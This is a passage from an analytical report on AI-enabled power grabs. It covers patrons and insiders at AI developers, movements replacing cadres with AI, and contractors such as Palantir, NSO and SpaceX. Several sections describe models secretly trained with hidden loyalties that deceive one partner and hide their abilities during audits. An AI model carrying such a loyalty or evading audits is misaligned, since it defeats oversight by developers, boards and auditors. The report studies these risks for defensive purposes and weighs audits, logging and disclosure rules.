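| Insider shares half | 5 |
| Insider shares a third | 0 |
| Insider shares a fifth | −4 |
| Insider shares half, but failure costs the patron another 20 | −9 |
| Insider shares a fifth, but the patron gets early access worth 6 during the attempt | 2 |

The fourth row may be the most realistic for a billionaire, because plotters could lose their fortunes and their freedom if a coup failed. In this example, the deal is a bad one if the penalty for failure is above about 7, even if the insider is completely honest. The last row shows why patrons would want to be rewarded along the way. Shares, contracts and early access keep their value even if the plot fails, though an insider who gives away too many of these benefits may attract attention.

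An insider who succeeds has little reason to share power with their backer. Boris Berezovsky, who controlled Russia's main television channel, used it to help Vladimir Putin win the presidency in March 2000. By the end of that year Berezovsky was living abroad to avoid prosecution, and he soon gave up his stake in the channel. Putin by then controlled the police and the courts, and did not need Berezovsky's help to keep that control.

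Putin still depended on many other people, including officials, security chiefs and more obedient businessmen, and had to keep them reasonably content. AI could remove this restraint because, as Davidson and colleagues point out, a coup leader could replace all human supporters, even the closest allies, with loyal AI systems. A patron who had contributed money, staff or publicity would then be especially easy to discard.

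Patrons therefore need leverage that lasts beyond the takeover. Evidence of the insider's crimes would be useful only until the insider controlled the prosecutors. Data centres and power stations would still matter afterwards, but the new ruler could send soldiers to take them. A foreign government could keep its chips and army out of the ruler's reach, so a state fund could be a stronger patron than a private billionaire. A small state would still struggle to pressure a superpower.

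The patron might also demand that the AI systems obey both partners, so that neither could act alone. But the insider's staff or AI would train those systems, and the patron would have to check the result. The insider could deceive the patron in the same way as they deceive everyone else, by training the systems to hide whom they serve. The systems would seem loyal to both partners but obey only the insider. A patron with enough expertise to rule this out would almost be a frontier developer.

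This problem should deter many patrons who want a personal share of power, but it deters people much less if they want the same outcome as the insider. If a donor cares mainly about ending a particular tax or imposing a religious law, and the insider sincerely agrees, the donor gets what they want without the insider having to share power. Some rich people will also go ahead because they overestimate how much the insider needs them.

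### What could expose or stop a deal

Rival investors have a strong reason to object if a developer openly favours one of them. Amazon, for example, would not want Google to get better access to Claude. A developer with several funders can also refuse an improper request from any one of them. But investors mostly see accounts and contracts, and would probably not notice a hidden change to a model. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have also each invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so they have less reason to expose either developer than an investor in only its rival would.

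A board can dismiss a chief executive who makes a secret deal, provided it finds out and can withstand the reaction. After the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman from OpenAI in 2023, directors know they need to prepare evidence they can make public, have a credible successor ready, and make sure the main suppliers won't side with the person they remove. A board has more freedom to act if the developer can use several companies' chips.

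Employees are well placed to notice strange instructions or missing training records. At OpenAI in 2023, though, nearly all of them backed the chief executive, and most knew little about the board's reasons for firing him. Staff whose savings depend on the company's share price may hesitate to report something that would make the price collapse. Employees will also lose power as AI does more of the research.

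Davidson and colleagues recommend that auditors look for secret loyalties by examining the model, its training data and the code that trained it. They also recommend that developers have security that holds even against senior executives, and that AI systems that do research refuse to insert secret loyalties. But auditors may have less access than they need, or weaker AI than the company they are checking, and a secretly loyal model could hide its abilities during tests.

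Repeated audits would help if they used different methods. If a loyalty had to pass through five generations of models, and each audit had an independent 20 per cent chance of finding it, the chance of discovery would be 67 per cent. If all five audits used the same method and that method had a blind spot, the later ones might add nothing. Even a modest chance of discovery could deter a patron, because failure would have serious consequences.

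Disclosure rules work best at revealing ownership. Since its listing, Anthropic has had to publicly disclose its large shareholders and voting arrangements. In June, OpenAI filed confidential paperwork for a listing but said that some of what it wanted to do was "likely easier as a private company" (O'Brien 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). Altman has since ruled out a listing in 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Next Round*.

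Developers disclose less about how they use their models internally. In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues found that developers were not required to publish the capabilities of models they used only internally. A California law passed later that year requires large developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use, and it protects employees who report such risks. Its definition of catastrophe covers deaths and large financial damage, so a developer that secretly gave a patron a more obedient model might have nothing to report.

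A rule aimed at patrons could require developers to log everyone who uses an unreleased model, including executives and their guests, and let an outside body inspect the log. This would make private early access much riskier, and such access is one of the few rewards a patron can get before having to trust the insider. The log would not reveal whether a model had been secretly trained to be loyal to someone.

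## Ideological and religious movements that use AI in place of cadres

Members of a movement have less reason to distrust each other than self-interested patrons and insiders do, because they want the same outcome and many will work for it unpaid. But most movements depend on a small number of cadres, the committed members who organise, persuade and administer. Cadres take years to train. A movement that could use AI in their place might grow much faster, or pursue a secret plan with far fewer people.

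### What cadres do and why they are scarce

Lenin wrote *What Is to Be Done?* (1902) to persuade Russia's socialists to build their party around professional revolutionaries. He argued that Russia had a mass of discontented people willing to help but very few who could organise them. He wanted a small core to do everything that had to stay secret, such as drafting leaflets and appointing local leaders, while many more supporters did small jobs. One supporter, a factory inspector, passed on information but complained that he never knew whether it reached anyone who could use it. Lenin thought some sympathisers would be worth more to the party in an official post than as short-term revolutionaries, provided an experienced organisation looked after them.

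Philip Selznick's *The Organizational Weapon* (1952) examined how communist parties used cadres. According to Blumer's *Review of The Organizational Weapon*, small, concealed groups of disciplined members joined trade unions, veterans' associations and youth groups, worked energetically for those organisations' own goals, and rose into official posts. They had to neutralise rival leaders and get ordinary members to accept their authority as legitimate before they could use the organisation for the party. Blumer's only criticism is that Selznick neglects the many cases in which this failed.

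A movement also has to know whom it can trust, because any group that shares benefits attracts people who enjoy them without contributing. Iannaccone (1992), in *Sacrifice and stigma*, argues that strange rules and sacrifices can benefit a group even if all its members are perfectly rational. Distinctive clothes, dietary rules and bans on outside entertainment put off the half-hearted, and those who stay come to rely on the group for company. He applies the argument to communes and political parties as well as religions.

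Iannaccone and Berman argue in *Religious extremism* that strict sects are good at both clandestine violence and running schools and clinics because members who have passed such tests can count on each other. They consider Hamas a more effective terrorist organisation than Fatah, which is secular, even though Fatah has more experience.

They also find that outside money disrupts this arrangement, because richer benefits attract more free-riders unless the group demands more sacrifice. AI labour might have a similar effect. Someone who has spent every evening for two years translating sermons and updating membership lists has shown commitment. If agents do that work, leaders lose one way of telling who can be trusted with something dangerous, and would need other tests.

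### Which of these tasks AI can do

Movements already use AI to make propaganda. VOX-Pol's *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* (2026) describes AI images and videos from jihadist, far-right and nihilistic networks. Jihadist supporters tend to avoid gore, because it might trigger moderation, and human faces, because Salafi teaching forbids depicting them. Far-right users make jokey pictures of mass murderers, and some of these have attracted thousands of reactions on platforms such as TikTok. In these networks, AI has taken over some of the work of illustrators and video editors.

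Reacting to a post on TikTok is far from joining a movement. In DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026), Emily Klein of Moonshot, a counter-extremism organisation unrelated to the Chinese AI developer, said there isn't necessarily evidence that AI is causing more people to become terrorists, although a chatbot may encourage someone in a grievance they already hold.

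Experiments show that AI can change people's opinions in open conversation, but joining a movement also means giving up time, money and perhaps safety. Iannaccone and Berman point out that people find testimony most credible when the speaker has little to gain from it or a lot to lose. A chatbot can't meet that standard the way a friend who has left a good career for the cause can, but it may help a convert stay committed. Islamic State used "virtual planners" to encourage and guide lone attackers over the internet. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, told DW that such attackers now get some of this support from chatbots, though he would not say that AI had replaced the human planners.

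ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* counts at least eleven extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. Such plots seriously endanger the public, but they don't give a movement an organisation.

The best evidence on an organised group comes from Nigeria. Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge held 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist movement, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. They said both main factions used commercial AI models for planning, logistics and reviewing attacks. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* reports that the factions set up AI teams of five to 20 people. Islamic State began training members of one faction around 2023 and supplied laptops and paid subscriptions. Leaders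 allow only trusted, trained operators and certain ranks to use the models, according to Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026).

So far, Boko Haram has had to train a new kind of cadre to use AI. The closest evidence of AI replacing cadres comes from former commanders, who said it helped them coordinate attacks with smaller units. They were recalling events mostly from 2024, and there is no identical group without AI to compare Boko Haram with. The models they used were also much weaker than today's, so a movement starting now might need fewer specialists.

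Lawful parties have tried AI more openly. Takahiro Anno, an engineer, came fifth in Tokyo's 2024 election for governor, in which he used an AI avatar to answer about 8,600 questions from voters. The next year he founded a party and won a seat in Japan's upper house. Another Japanese party, the Path to Rebirth, announced in 2025 that an AI would lead it and decide how to share out its resources, after its candidates failed to win any seats. A doctoral student became its formal leader. AI can do much of a party's routine administration, but agents still fail at more than half of freelance projects, so somebody has to check their work. Members also seem unlikely to accept an agent's decision about which of two rivals should run the local branch.

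AI can help a person get and keep a post in a ministry or an army, though it cannot hold the post itself. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that North Korean workers with little English or programming skill had used Claude to pass interviews for remote jobs at large American technology companies and do the work. A movement could use the same method to place members in private firms. This would be harder in an army, which would want to meet recruits and check their backgrounds, and the movement would still need one loyal person for each post.

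Even a movement with thousands of cadres can lose them quickly. Followers of the Turkish preacher Fethullah Gülen spent decades taking jobs in the police, courts and civil service. Turkey's government blamed them for the failed coup of July 2016, which Gülen denied ordering, and dismissed more than 100,000 public employees.

No public evidence yet shows a movement using AI to manage hidden supporters inside a government. This might be the most valuable use of AI for a movement, because it addresses Lenin's complaint that there were many helpers but few organisers. An agent could stay in touch with thousands of sympathetic officials, such as factory inspectors, ask each for something small, and tell them what came of it.

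### How much easier a small group's secret is to keep

Suppose every member of a group independently has a 1 per cent chance of exposing its plan. The chance that nobody does is:

chance of secrecy = (1 − 0.01)^(number of members)

This is 13 per cent with 200 members and 90 per cent with ten. The table gives the results for more and less reliable members.

| Chance that each member exposes the plan | 10 members | 50 members | 200 members |
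|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 5% | 60% | 8% | Under 0.01% |

Members' conviction can matter as much as a group's size in keeping a plot secret. A group of 200 whose members each have a 0.1 per cent chance of talking is far more likely to keep its secret than a group of 50 at 5 per cent each. The screening that Iannaccone describes is therefore very useful to plotters. A movement that replaces its most devoted members with AI might gain less than it expects, because those members were already unlikely to talk.

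The longer a plan takes, the less likely it is to stay secret. If each member has a 1 per cent chance of revealing it each year, a three-year plan has a 74 per cent chance of staying secret with ten members and a 0.2 per cent chance with 200.

Members' decisions are also unlikely to be independent, which reduces the advantage of a small group. Suppose morale is so good in half of all movements that nobody talks, and in the other half each member has a 2 per cent chance of talking. The average chance is still 1 per cent, but a movement of 200 now keeps its secret 51 per cent of the time, and a movement of ten 91 per cent of the time.

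If a movement uses a hosted model, its AI provider could also expose the plan. If the provider had a 20 per cent chance of noticing and exposing it, the chance of ten members keeping it secret would fall from 90 per cent to 72. They would still be more likely to keep the secret than 200 people without AI unless the provider's chance of exposing them was above about 85 per cent.

Providers probably fall well short of that. Tech Against Terrorism, an online watchdog, sent 27 models more than 2,300 requests based on real terrorist cases, and 32 per cent produced usable information, according to DW. The test measured only refusals, so a provider might still notice a request that its model had answered. Even then, the provider may not warn anyone. DW reported in July 2026 that British Columbia would sue OpenAI for failing to report violent ChatGPT activity by an 18-year-old who later carried out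 a school shooting.

If a group downloads a model and runs it itself, no provider monitors its use, but the group needs people to run it. Adding five engineers would bring the group from 10 people to 15 and lower the chance that it keeps its secret from 90 to 86 per cent.

The agent's records may be a bigger problem. A human cadre can betray only what he knows. Lenin wanted to divide the work into small tasks partly to make it harder for the police to catch all the helpers or build a serious case on one arrest. An agent that coordinates everyone needs information about everyone, so police who seized the computer it ran on might find dated records of the entire membership.

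### Three movements that sought power or protection

In 1981 followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh bought a ranch in Wasco County, Oregon, and built a town on it. By 1984 they wanted a majority on the county's three-member governing body. They brought in thousands of homeless people from other parts of the country, who they hoped would vote for their candidates. Some of the leaders also had followers poison food in local restaurants, as a trial of a plan to keep other residents from voting. The poisoning made 751 people ill.

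The plan failed before election day. The county clerk required new voters to attend hearings on whether they were residents, and the movement gave up its campaign. The poisoning stayed secret for about a year, until Rajneesh himself accused his former secretary and her allies, who had left the commune. She went to prison, he left the United States and the commune closed.

The movement had thousands of followers working without pay, as well as capable lawyers and administrators, but it didn't have enough voters. Most people in the county did not want to live under its rule. The only quick way to outnumber them was to register new voters, and the clerk controlled registration. AI might have helped the lawyers fight the clerk's decision, but AI agents could not have registered to vote.

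In the 1970s, members of the Church of Scientology working for its intelligence arm, the Guardian's Office, took jobs at the Internal Revenue Service and the Justice Department and copied thousands of documents, many of them about the church. One of the organisers, Michael Meisner, surrendered to the FBI in June 1977, and agents raided the church's offices the next month. Courts convicted eleven members, including the founder's wife, Mary Sue Hubbard. The church later dissolved the Guardian's Office and blamed the crimes on it.

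Here too, the church had enough labour and skill, and the state ended the operation after an insider talked. The church achieved more by acting openly. In 1993 the IRS granted it the tax exemption it had wanted for decades, after the church and its members had brought more than 2,000 lawsuits against the agency. It's unclear how much the lawsuits contributed. AI would make a campaign like this much cheaper, but it would also help the IRS respond to one. The exemption gave the church no authority over anyone outside it.

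Before the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo turned to mass murder, its leader, Shoko Asahara, and 24 other members ran for parliament in 1990. All of them lost, and Asahara received 1,783 votes. By 1995 the sect had about 10,000 members in Japan, a large fortune and some trained scientists. Its attempts at biological weapons failed, but its chemical attacks in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than 20 people and injured thousands. Police raided its buildings two days after the Tokyo attack and arrested most of its leaders within months.

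A lack of skill limited Aum more than it limited the other two movements, and better AI might have made its attacks deadlier. Deadlier attacks would not have made Asahara ruler of Japan, because the sect had almost no support outside its membership and a worse attack would have given the state even more reason to destroy it.

Aum also shows that a tip from a former member does not always stop a group. In November 1989 six members murdered a lawyer who was investigating the sect, along with his wife and baby son. One of the killers left a few months later and anonymously sent the police a map to the child's grave. Officers searched and found nothing, and the case stayed unsolved until 1995.

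### A movement's strength in numbers

These cases support the view that a movement's strength comes from its people. Members vote, donate, attend protests and vouch for the cause to their neighbours. AI agents can do none of this in their own right, however many there are. The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan found that nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 succeeded about twice as often as violent ones, and they attributed much of the difference to higher participation. Soldiers who would fire on 50 armed men may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. A movement that replaced most of its members with AI would lose this protection.

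A large membership is not enough to secure power either. Egypt's Muslim Brotherhood had hundreds of thousands of members and had done charitable work for decades. Its candidate, Mohamed Morsi, won the presidency in 2012, but the army removed him a year later.

AI may therefore help most where a movement already has a large following and too few organisers. Iannaccone and Berman note that sects gain support by providing what a badly functioning government does not. Hezbollah used money from Iran to build a network of schools, clinics and welfare organisations in Lebanon, and the Taliban first won support by protecting Afghans from warlords. If AI did a clinic's accounts, ordering and patient records, the same number of nurses could treat more people. The movement would win more gratitude and would still have the nurses, who recruit for it.

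Automation could later weaken every mass movement. Davidson and colleagues suggest that a government with enough loyal AI workers could ignore strikes and civil disobedience. A movement with ten million members would then lose much of its power to bring the country to a halt, although it could still win an election if the government held one.

### Ideologies among AI developers' staff and funders

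Some critics think the movements to worry about are ideologies that already have followers inside AI developers, rather than outside sects. In a 2024 paper, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued that a group of related beliefs drives the race to build artificial general intelligence. These beliefs include transhumanism, which favours using technology to go beyond human limits, and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many effective altruists think advanced AI could wipe out humanity.

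Effective altruism's connections to AI companies and government are mostly public. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to the movement, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and received a seat on its board. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk, led Anthropic's first big investment round in 2021. The head of the Centre for Effective Altruism has served as an Anthropic trustee. Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy was also financing a Horizon Institute for Public Service programme that placed AI policy fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. This somewhat resembles the placement of cadres that Selznick described, although the fellows did not hide who had sent them.

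Those accused dispute much of this. Horizon's director said the fellowship did not pursue any particular policy agenda. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said in 2025 that she did not identify with the term "effective altruism". That year David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of scaring people to win regulations that suited the company. Her brother Dario replied that the California law Anthropic had backed exempted smaller companies. Effective altruists also object to Gebru and Torres's grouping, since many in the movement want AI development to slow down.

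The opposite ideology, effective accelerationism, also has powerful followers. They want AI to advance as fast as possible, and Marc Andreessen, who later helped to fund Leading the Future, praised them in a 2023 manifesto. He argues that delaying AI will lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. The people who fund and run AI developers therefore do not form a single movement, and each side spends a lot of money trying to defeat the other.

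The critics are right that it matters where a movement's members work. A dozen believers who train a frontier model can affect what it refuses and whose instructions it follows, while Aum Shinrikyo's 10,000 members could not have done so without an insider. Shared conviction also makes people less likely to report each other.

Davidson and colleagues include ideology among the possible motives for seizing power, along with the belief that not seizing it would lead to a catastrophe. Someone who sincerely thought a rival's AI would kill everyone might find the second motive hard to resist. Davidson and colleagues don't say how many such people exist. Their research institute and 80,000 Hours are both close to effective altruism, so members of the accused movement have also produced much of the research on preventing AI-enabled coups.

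The evidence so far shows influence rather than control. Two of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had links to effective altruism, and many commentators believed the movement influenced the decision. Toner said the board dismissed Altman because it could not trust what he told it. Staff and investors, most of whom had no such links, got the decision reversed within five days. A stronger case against any of these networks would need evidence of concealment, such as employees secretly taking instructions from a funder or training a model to favour their cause without telling the company.

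## Contractors that join state data, AI models and enforcement

Governments pay some outsiders to work in their agencies, so these outsiders don't need to hide followers there. Data-integration contractors, which link and analyse an agency's databases, are the main example. The best documented is Palantir, an American company that Peter Thiel, Alex Karp and others founded in 2003. It sells software that works on top of other companies' AI and, according to The Information, doesn't develop large language models itself.

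Palantir earned $953 million from the US government in the third quarter of 2026, almost twice as much as a year earlier (Gerut, 2026, *Palantir's revenue rises 96% to $2.3 billion*). The US government accounted for about 41 per cent of its revenue that quarter. Sales to American companies reached $984 million, overtaking sales to the US government for the first time.

### From a database to an arrest or a strike

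Suppose an immigration agency wants someone's current address. Without integration software, an officer might have to write to the tax office and the health department, where clerks could ask what the information was for. The software links these records in a common data layer, matching "J. Smith" in one file with "John Smith" in another. A model can then search the linked records and rank people or places. An official chooses from the list, and officers make the arrest. A military system works in much the same way, but the list contains targets and the last step is a strike.

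| Link in the chain | Who is formally in charge | What the contractor can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Separate databases | The agencies that collected the records | Little, until it gets access |
| Common data layer | The agency that buys the software | How the software matches records and applies permissions |
| AI model | The agency, though a developer may set limits | Which models are available and how they connect to the data |
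| Ranked list | The agency that sets the criteria | How the software turns criteria into scores |
| Decision | An official or commander | What that person sees first |
| Arrest or strike | Police, immigration officers or soldiers | Almost nothing |

The agency that buys the system usually controls the logs of who searched for whom, so anyone investigating the agency has to ask it for the evidence.

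The contractor has most influence in the middle of the chain, which is also where it is hardest to replace. A new supplier would have to rebuild the matching rules and permissions, and the agency would have to retrain its staff. These switching costs let the contractor charge more than a rival would:

highest yearly price = rival's yearly price + switching cost ÷ years of use

If a rival charges $40 million a year, switching to it would cost $50 million and the agency plans to use the system for five years, the current contractor can charge up to $50 million a year before switching saves money. If switching cost only $10 million, the limit would be $42 million a year. An army at war may keep its contractor even above that limit, because it cannot risk months of disruption.

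### Immigration enforcement

Palantir has supplied Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports people, for more than a decade. In April 2025 ICE added about $30 million to an existing contract for ImmigrationOS, a system to help it choose whom to deport, follow cases and record who has left the country. ICE did not invite other bids. It argued that only Palantir could deliver in time, partly because the company already knew ICE's systems from its earlier work.

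ICE also uses a Palantir tool to find neighbourhoods where many potential deportation targets live, according to Yildirim (2026), in *Palantir Hires Former Democratic Senator and Braces for Political Backlash*. 404 Media, the news site that revealed the tool, reported that it scores each address by how likely it is to be current. Officers still decide where to go, but an officer in a hurry could mistake a high score for evidence that the person should be deported, when it only means that the person probably lives there.

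Government officials, not Palantir, decide which databases ICE may use. In April 2025 the Treasury agreed to let ICE request taxpayers' addresses, and the acting head of the tax agency, the IRS, resigned soon afterwards, reportedly in part over the agreement. ICE requested addresses for roughly 1.28 million people, and the IRS supplied about 47,000 in August. In November a federal judge blocked the policy as probably unlawful.

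Democrats in Congress had already written to Palantir about a possible government "mega-database" (Common Dreams, *Dems Press Palantir on Trump-Era Contracts for 'Mega-Database' of Americans' Info*, 2025). Palantir denies that it enables mass surveillance, and its new adviser Jon Tester says it does not build massive databases. Tester's claim may be literally true, but if an officer can search ten linked databases at once, it makes little difference to the person they are looking for that the records are stored separately.

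### Maven and the strikes on Iran

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to label objects in drone footage. Google worked on it at first but let its contract lapse after thousands of employees protested in 2018. The Pentagon continued the project with other companies, including Palantir.

Palantir's Maven Smart System now combines radar signals, satellite images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. It also identifies the unit best placed to strike a target and suggests how to attack, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The system also draws on social media and commercial data brokers, according to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute. Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that the number of users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than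 100,000 by September.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Using Maven, they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). One strike that day hit a girls' primary school in Minab. O'Connor reports that 156 civilians died, 120 of them children, while Iranian state media say that 168 children and 14 teachers died.

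The military had listed the building as a naval facility. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed, but recorded this in a tool that wasn't linked to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* reports that three sources told CNN the targeting platform had contained alerts to recheck old intelligence, and that officers ignored them to save time.

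Sources disagree about how much Maven was to blame for the Iran school strike. Yildirim cites a Bloomberg investigation that listed overreliance on Maven among several failures. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people. Palantir says its software does not make lethal decisions and that humans select and approve targets, according to a Reuters story carried by LexisNexis. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November.

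These accounts may all be partly right. People failed to check an old record, and software that quickly produces targets leaves less time to check each one unless the US military adds reviewers. Spending an hour on each of 1,000 targets would take only 125 people one eight-hour shift, but Jack Shanahan, the general who once ran Project Maven, said that even in 2017 he could barely find people trained in targeting.

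Some targeting experts want to prevent such errors by connecting more databases and adding more AI. That might well save lives, but it would also make the military more dependent on whoever connects the databases. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, made Maven a "program of record", which gives it its own line in the defence budget. The ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract had already risen from $480 million in 2024 to nearly $1.3 billion in 2025. In DefenseScoop's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026), a former senior defence official warns that if Maven becomes the military's main command platform, Palantir could be locked in for a decade.

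In the same month that Feinberg issued his order, the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic's model Claude ran inside Maven, and the Pentagon decided to replace Claude but keep Maven. This suggests that a contractor that supplies the data layer has a more secure position than a developer that supplies the model.

### Who owns the data and who can move it

Palantir responds to worries about its power by saying that customers own and control their data. On an investor call in summer 2026, it went further and said that organisations should own the "operational definition" of their data, logic, actions and security (Palantir, 2026).

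Palantir's contracts support the narrower claim. Its standard terms leave a customer's data with the customer and the software with Palantir. England's National Health Service (NHS) signed a contract worth up to £330 million with a Palantir-led group in 2023. NHS bodies remain legally responsible for patients' records under the contract, and Palantir may process the records only on their instructions. But the public could not check all the terms, because NHS England at first published the contract with most of its pages blacked out. The Next Web's *A Pentagon memo tells staff to spend $244m with Palantir* mentions that the NHS work has led to an error in disclosing patient data.

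Owning records is less useful to a customer that can't move the analysis built on them to another system. The New York police department cancelled its Palantir contract in 2017 and asked for the analysis its officers had produced with the software, in a format its new system could read. Nobody questioned that the police owned the original data. But according to BuzzFeed News, the police said Palantir had not supplied a usable version of the analysis, and Palantir disputed this.

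Government purchasing documents can present the features that make a contractor hard to replace as reasons to buy from it. A State Department notice published by HigherGov (2025), a site that tracks contracts, justifies buying Palantir's Foundry software by citing "proprietary" AI features that no other supplier offers. It also cites the benefits of Foundry's ontology, a map of what the records represent, such as people, vehicles and visas, and what users may do with each. A department that left Foundry could take its visa records but would have to rebuild the map elsewhere.

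Palantir is now extending this role to the AI models. With what it calls sovereign AI, a customer trains an open-weight model further on its own data and runs it through Palantir's software. Palantir (2026) said on its November investor call that, according to preliminary results, the arms maker L3Harris had used this method to outperform a frontier model in less than 48 hours and cut costs by 95 per cent. An agency that did the same would escape the limits that frontier developers put on their models, which the Pentagon fought Anthropic over, but it would depend more on Palantir. Nvidia told Palantir that it had to build its workflows in Palantir's software before it could start retraining its models.

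This retraining would also give a contractor a chance to plant a secret loyalty in the model, although there is no public evidence that Palantir has done so. An agency could make this harder by keeping the training data, having a second company repeat the training from the same open-weight model, and comparing how the two versions behave.

### How contractors win and keep the work

Palantir often starts with a small contract. In March 2020 it charged the NHS £1 to start handling Covid data. A £23 million contract followed in December, and the £330 million one three years later. Palantir said that one commercial customer, an industrial materials company, went from a pilot of nearly $3 million to a deal worth $29 million a year within about a quarter. Customers may sign larger contracts because they like the product, but the low starting price also gets an agency's data into the software before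 anyone has compared it with rivals.

US federal agencies have committed $3.2 billion to Palantir since 2024, about half of it through contracts with no other bidder, according to The Next Web. In 2025 the Army merged 75 contracts involving the company into one (U.S. Army, 2025). The merged contract is worth up to $10 billion over ten years, according to Bloomberg Government's *Palantir Deal Shifts Army IT Buying Strategy* (2025), but the Army need not spend the full amount.

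In an August 2026 memo with the subject line "Funding Palantir", Feinberg told officials to buy up to $243.9 million more from Palantir by the end of March. Wakeman (2026) points out in *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work* that Feinberg named no contract and gave none of the legal grounds for skipping a competition. The Pentagon called the memo standard practice and said similar ones go to many suppliers. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon's nascent BOND program informed Feinberg's new 'Funding Palantir' memo* (2026) traces the memo to a Pentagon programme called Business Operators for National Defense, but officials would not answer all of the outlet's questions.

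Personal ties make such decisions look worse. At least 100 administration officials have investments in Palantir, and President Trump's 2025 disclosure lists a holding of at least $1 million. Feinberg's disclosures list no Palantir holdings. Palantir has also hired many former staff of the White House, the Pentagon, the CIA and Congress, according to Tech Transparency Project's *Inside Palantir's Expanding Influence Operation* (2025).

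Palantir seems to want good relations with whichever party is in office, which makes sense because its largest single customer changes leadership every few years. Days after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, *Palantir hires a former Democratic senator* (Garrett, 2026) reported that the company had taken on Jon Tester, who represented Montana until 2025. Tester says the work is advisory, not lobbying. Palantir had already hired Mark Begich, a former Democratic senator from Alaska, as a lobbyist.

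### NSO Group

The Israeli company NSO Group sold governments Pegasus, spyware more intrusive than Palantir's software. Pegasus could take over a phone, read its messages and switch on its microphone. NSO said it sold only to government agencies for use against criminals and terrorists, and Israel's defence ministry had to license its exports.

Some governments used Pegasus on their opponents. In 2019 someone repeatedly hacked the phone of Krzysztof Brejza, who was running the Polish opposition's election campaign, and state television broadcast doctored versions of messages from it. The governing party won that year's election but lost the next one, in 2023. Pegasus gave the government information about its rivals but did not enable it to stay in office against the voters' wishes.

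NSO had more control over the spyware than its public statements suggested. WhatsApp, which sued NSO for hacking about 1,400 of its users, said in court filings that a customer only had to enter a phone number and NSO's system did the rest. NSO said it had cut off ten customers for misuse. So it could withdraw a powerful tool from a government, but this gave it no control over what that government did by other means.

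The United States had more power over NSO than NSO had over its customers. In November 2021 the Commerce Department put NSO on a blacklist that restricts its access to American technology, even though the FBI had bought a licence to test Pegasus. NSO's finances deteriorated. The American arms maker L3Harris dropped a plan to buy its technology after the White House objected. In 2025 a jury ordered NSO to pay WhatsApp about $168 million. The judge later cut this to around $4 million but banned NSO from targeting WhatsApp. American investors bought control of NSO that year.

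### Starlink in Ukraine

SpaceX has had far more leverage over a state than NSO did. Ukraine's army came to rely on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, within weeks of Russia's invasion in February 2022. That September, Ukraine planned to attack Russian warships near Crimea with sea drones guided through Starlink. SpaceX had not enabled coverage there, and Elon Musk refused an urgent request to turn it on because he thought doing so would make SpaceX complicit in a major escalation. His biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had switched off working coverage, then corrected this.

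Musk ordered a shutdown of working coverage later that month, during a Ukrainian counter-offensive in the Kherson region, Reuters reported in July 2025. Troops lost contact with their drones and an attempt to surround a Russian position stalled, though Ukraine later retook the area. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

Musk did not yet own an AI developer, so this is evidence of what someone without one can do. He could limit a military operation because Ukraine had no comparable service to switch to and could not arrest him or seize his satellites. Banning Starlink would have hurt Ukraine itself.

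The US government has power over SpaceX, which needs launch licences and radio frequencies from the government and earns a lot from government contracts. In 2023 the Pentagon signed a contract for Starlink service in Ukraine, which gave American officials more say over that service. Other states still depended on decisions made in the United States, by Musk or the government.

### Strengthening a government and replacing it

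There is good evidence that contractors strengthen whoever governs. Palantir served ICE under Barack Obama, Trump and Joe Biden, and each president could direct a similar system at different people. Combining state data also means that fewer people have to cooperate to use state records against someone, as DOGE showed when a small staff got into many agencies' systems. If one search replaces requests to five offices, the clerks in those offices lose the chance to refuse.

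It's harder to say how much difference the software makes. ICE can arrest more people partly because Congress gave it about $75 billion in 2025, far more than it spends on Palantir. Faster targeting had not won the war in Iran, which was still going on in November. O'Connor quotes Steven Feldstein, a former American official, as saying that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with success.

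The evidence that a contractor could rule in its own right is much weaker. Palantir cannot order an arrest or a strike, and its engineers need security clearances that the government can withdraw. If Palantir stopped supporting Maven to force a political concession, the disruption would do serious damage for a while. But the Pentagon could pressure the company, seek help from rivals and fall back on slower methods, and Palantir would risk 41 per cent of its revenue. Starlink gave Musk a veto over some operations in a foreign war, but no power to choose Ukraine's ministers or command its army.

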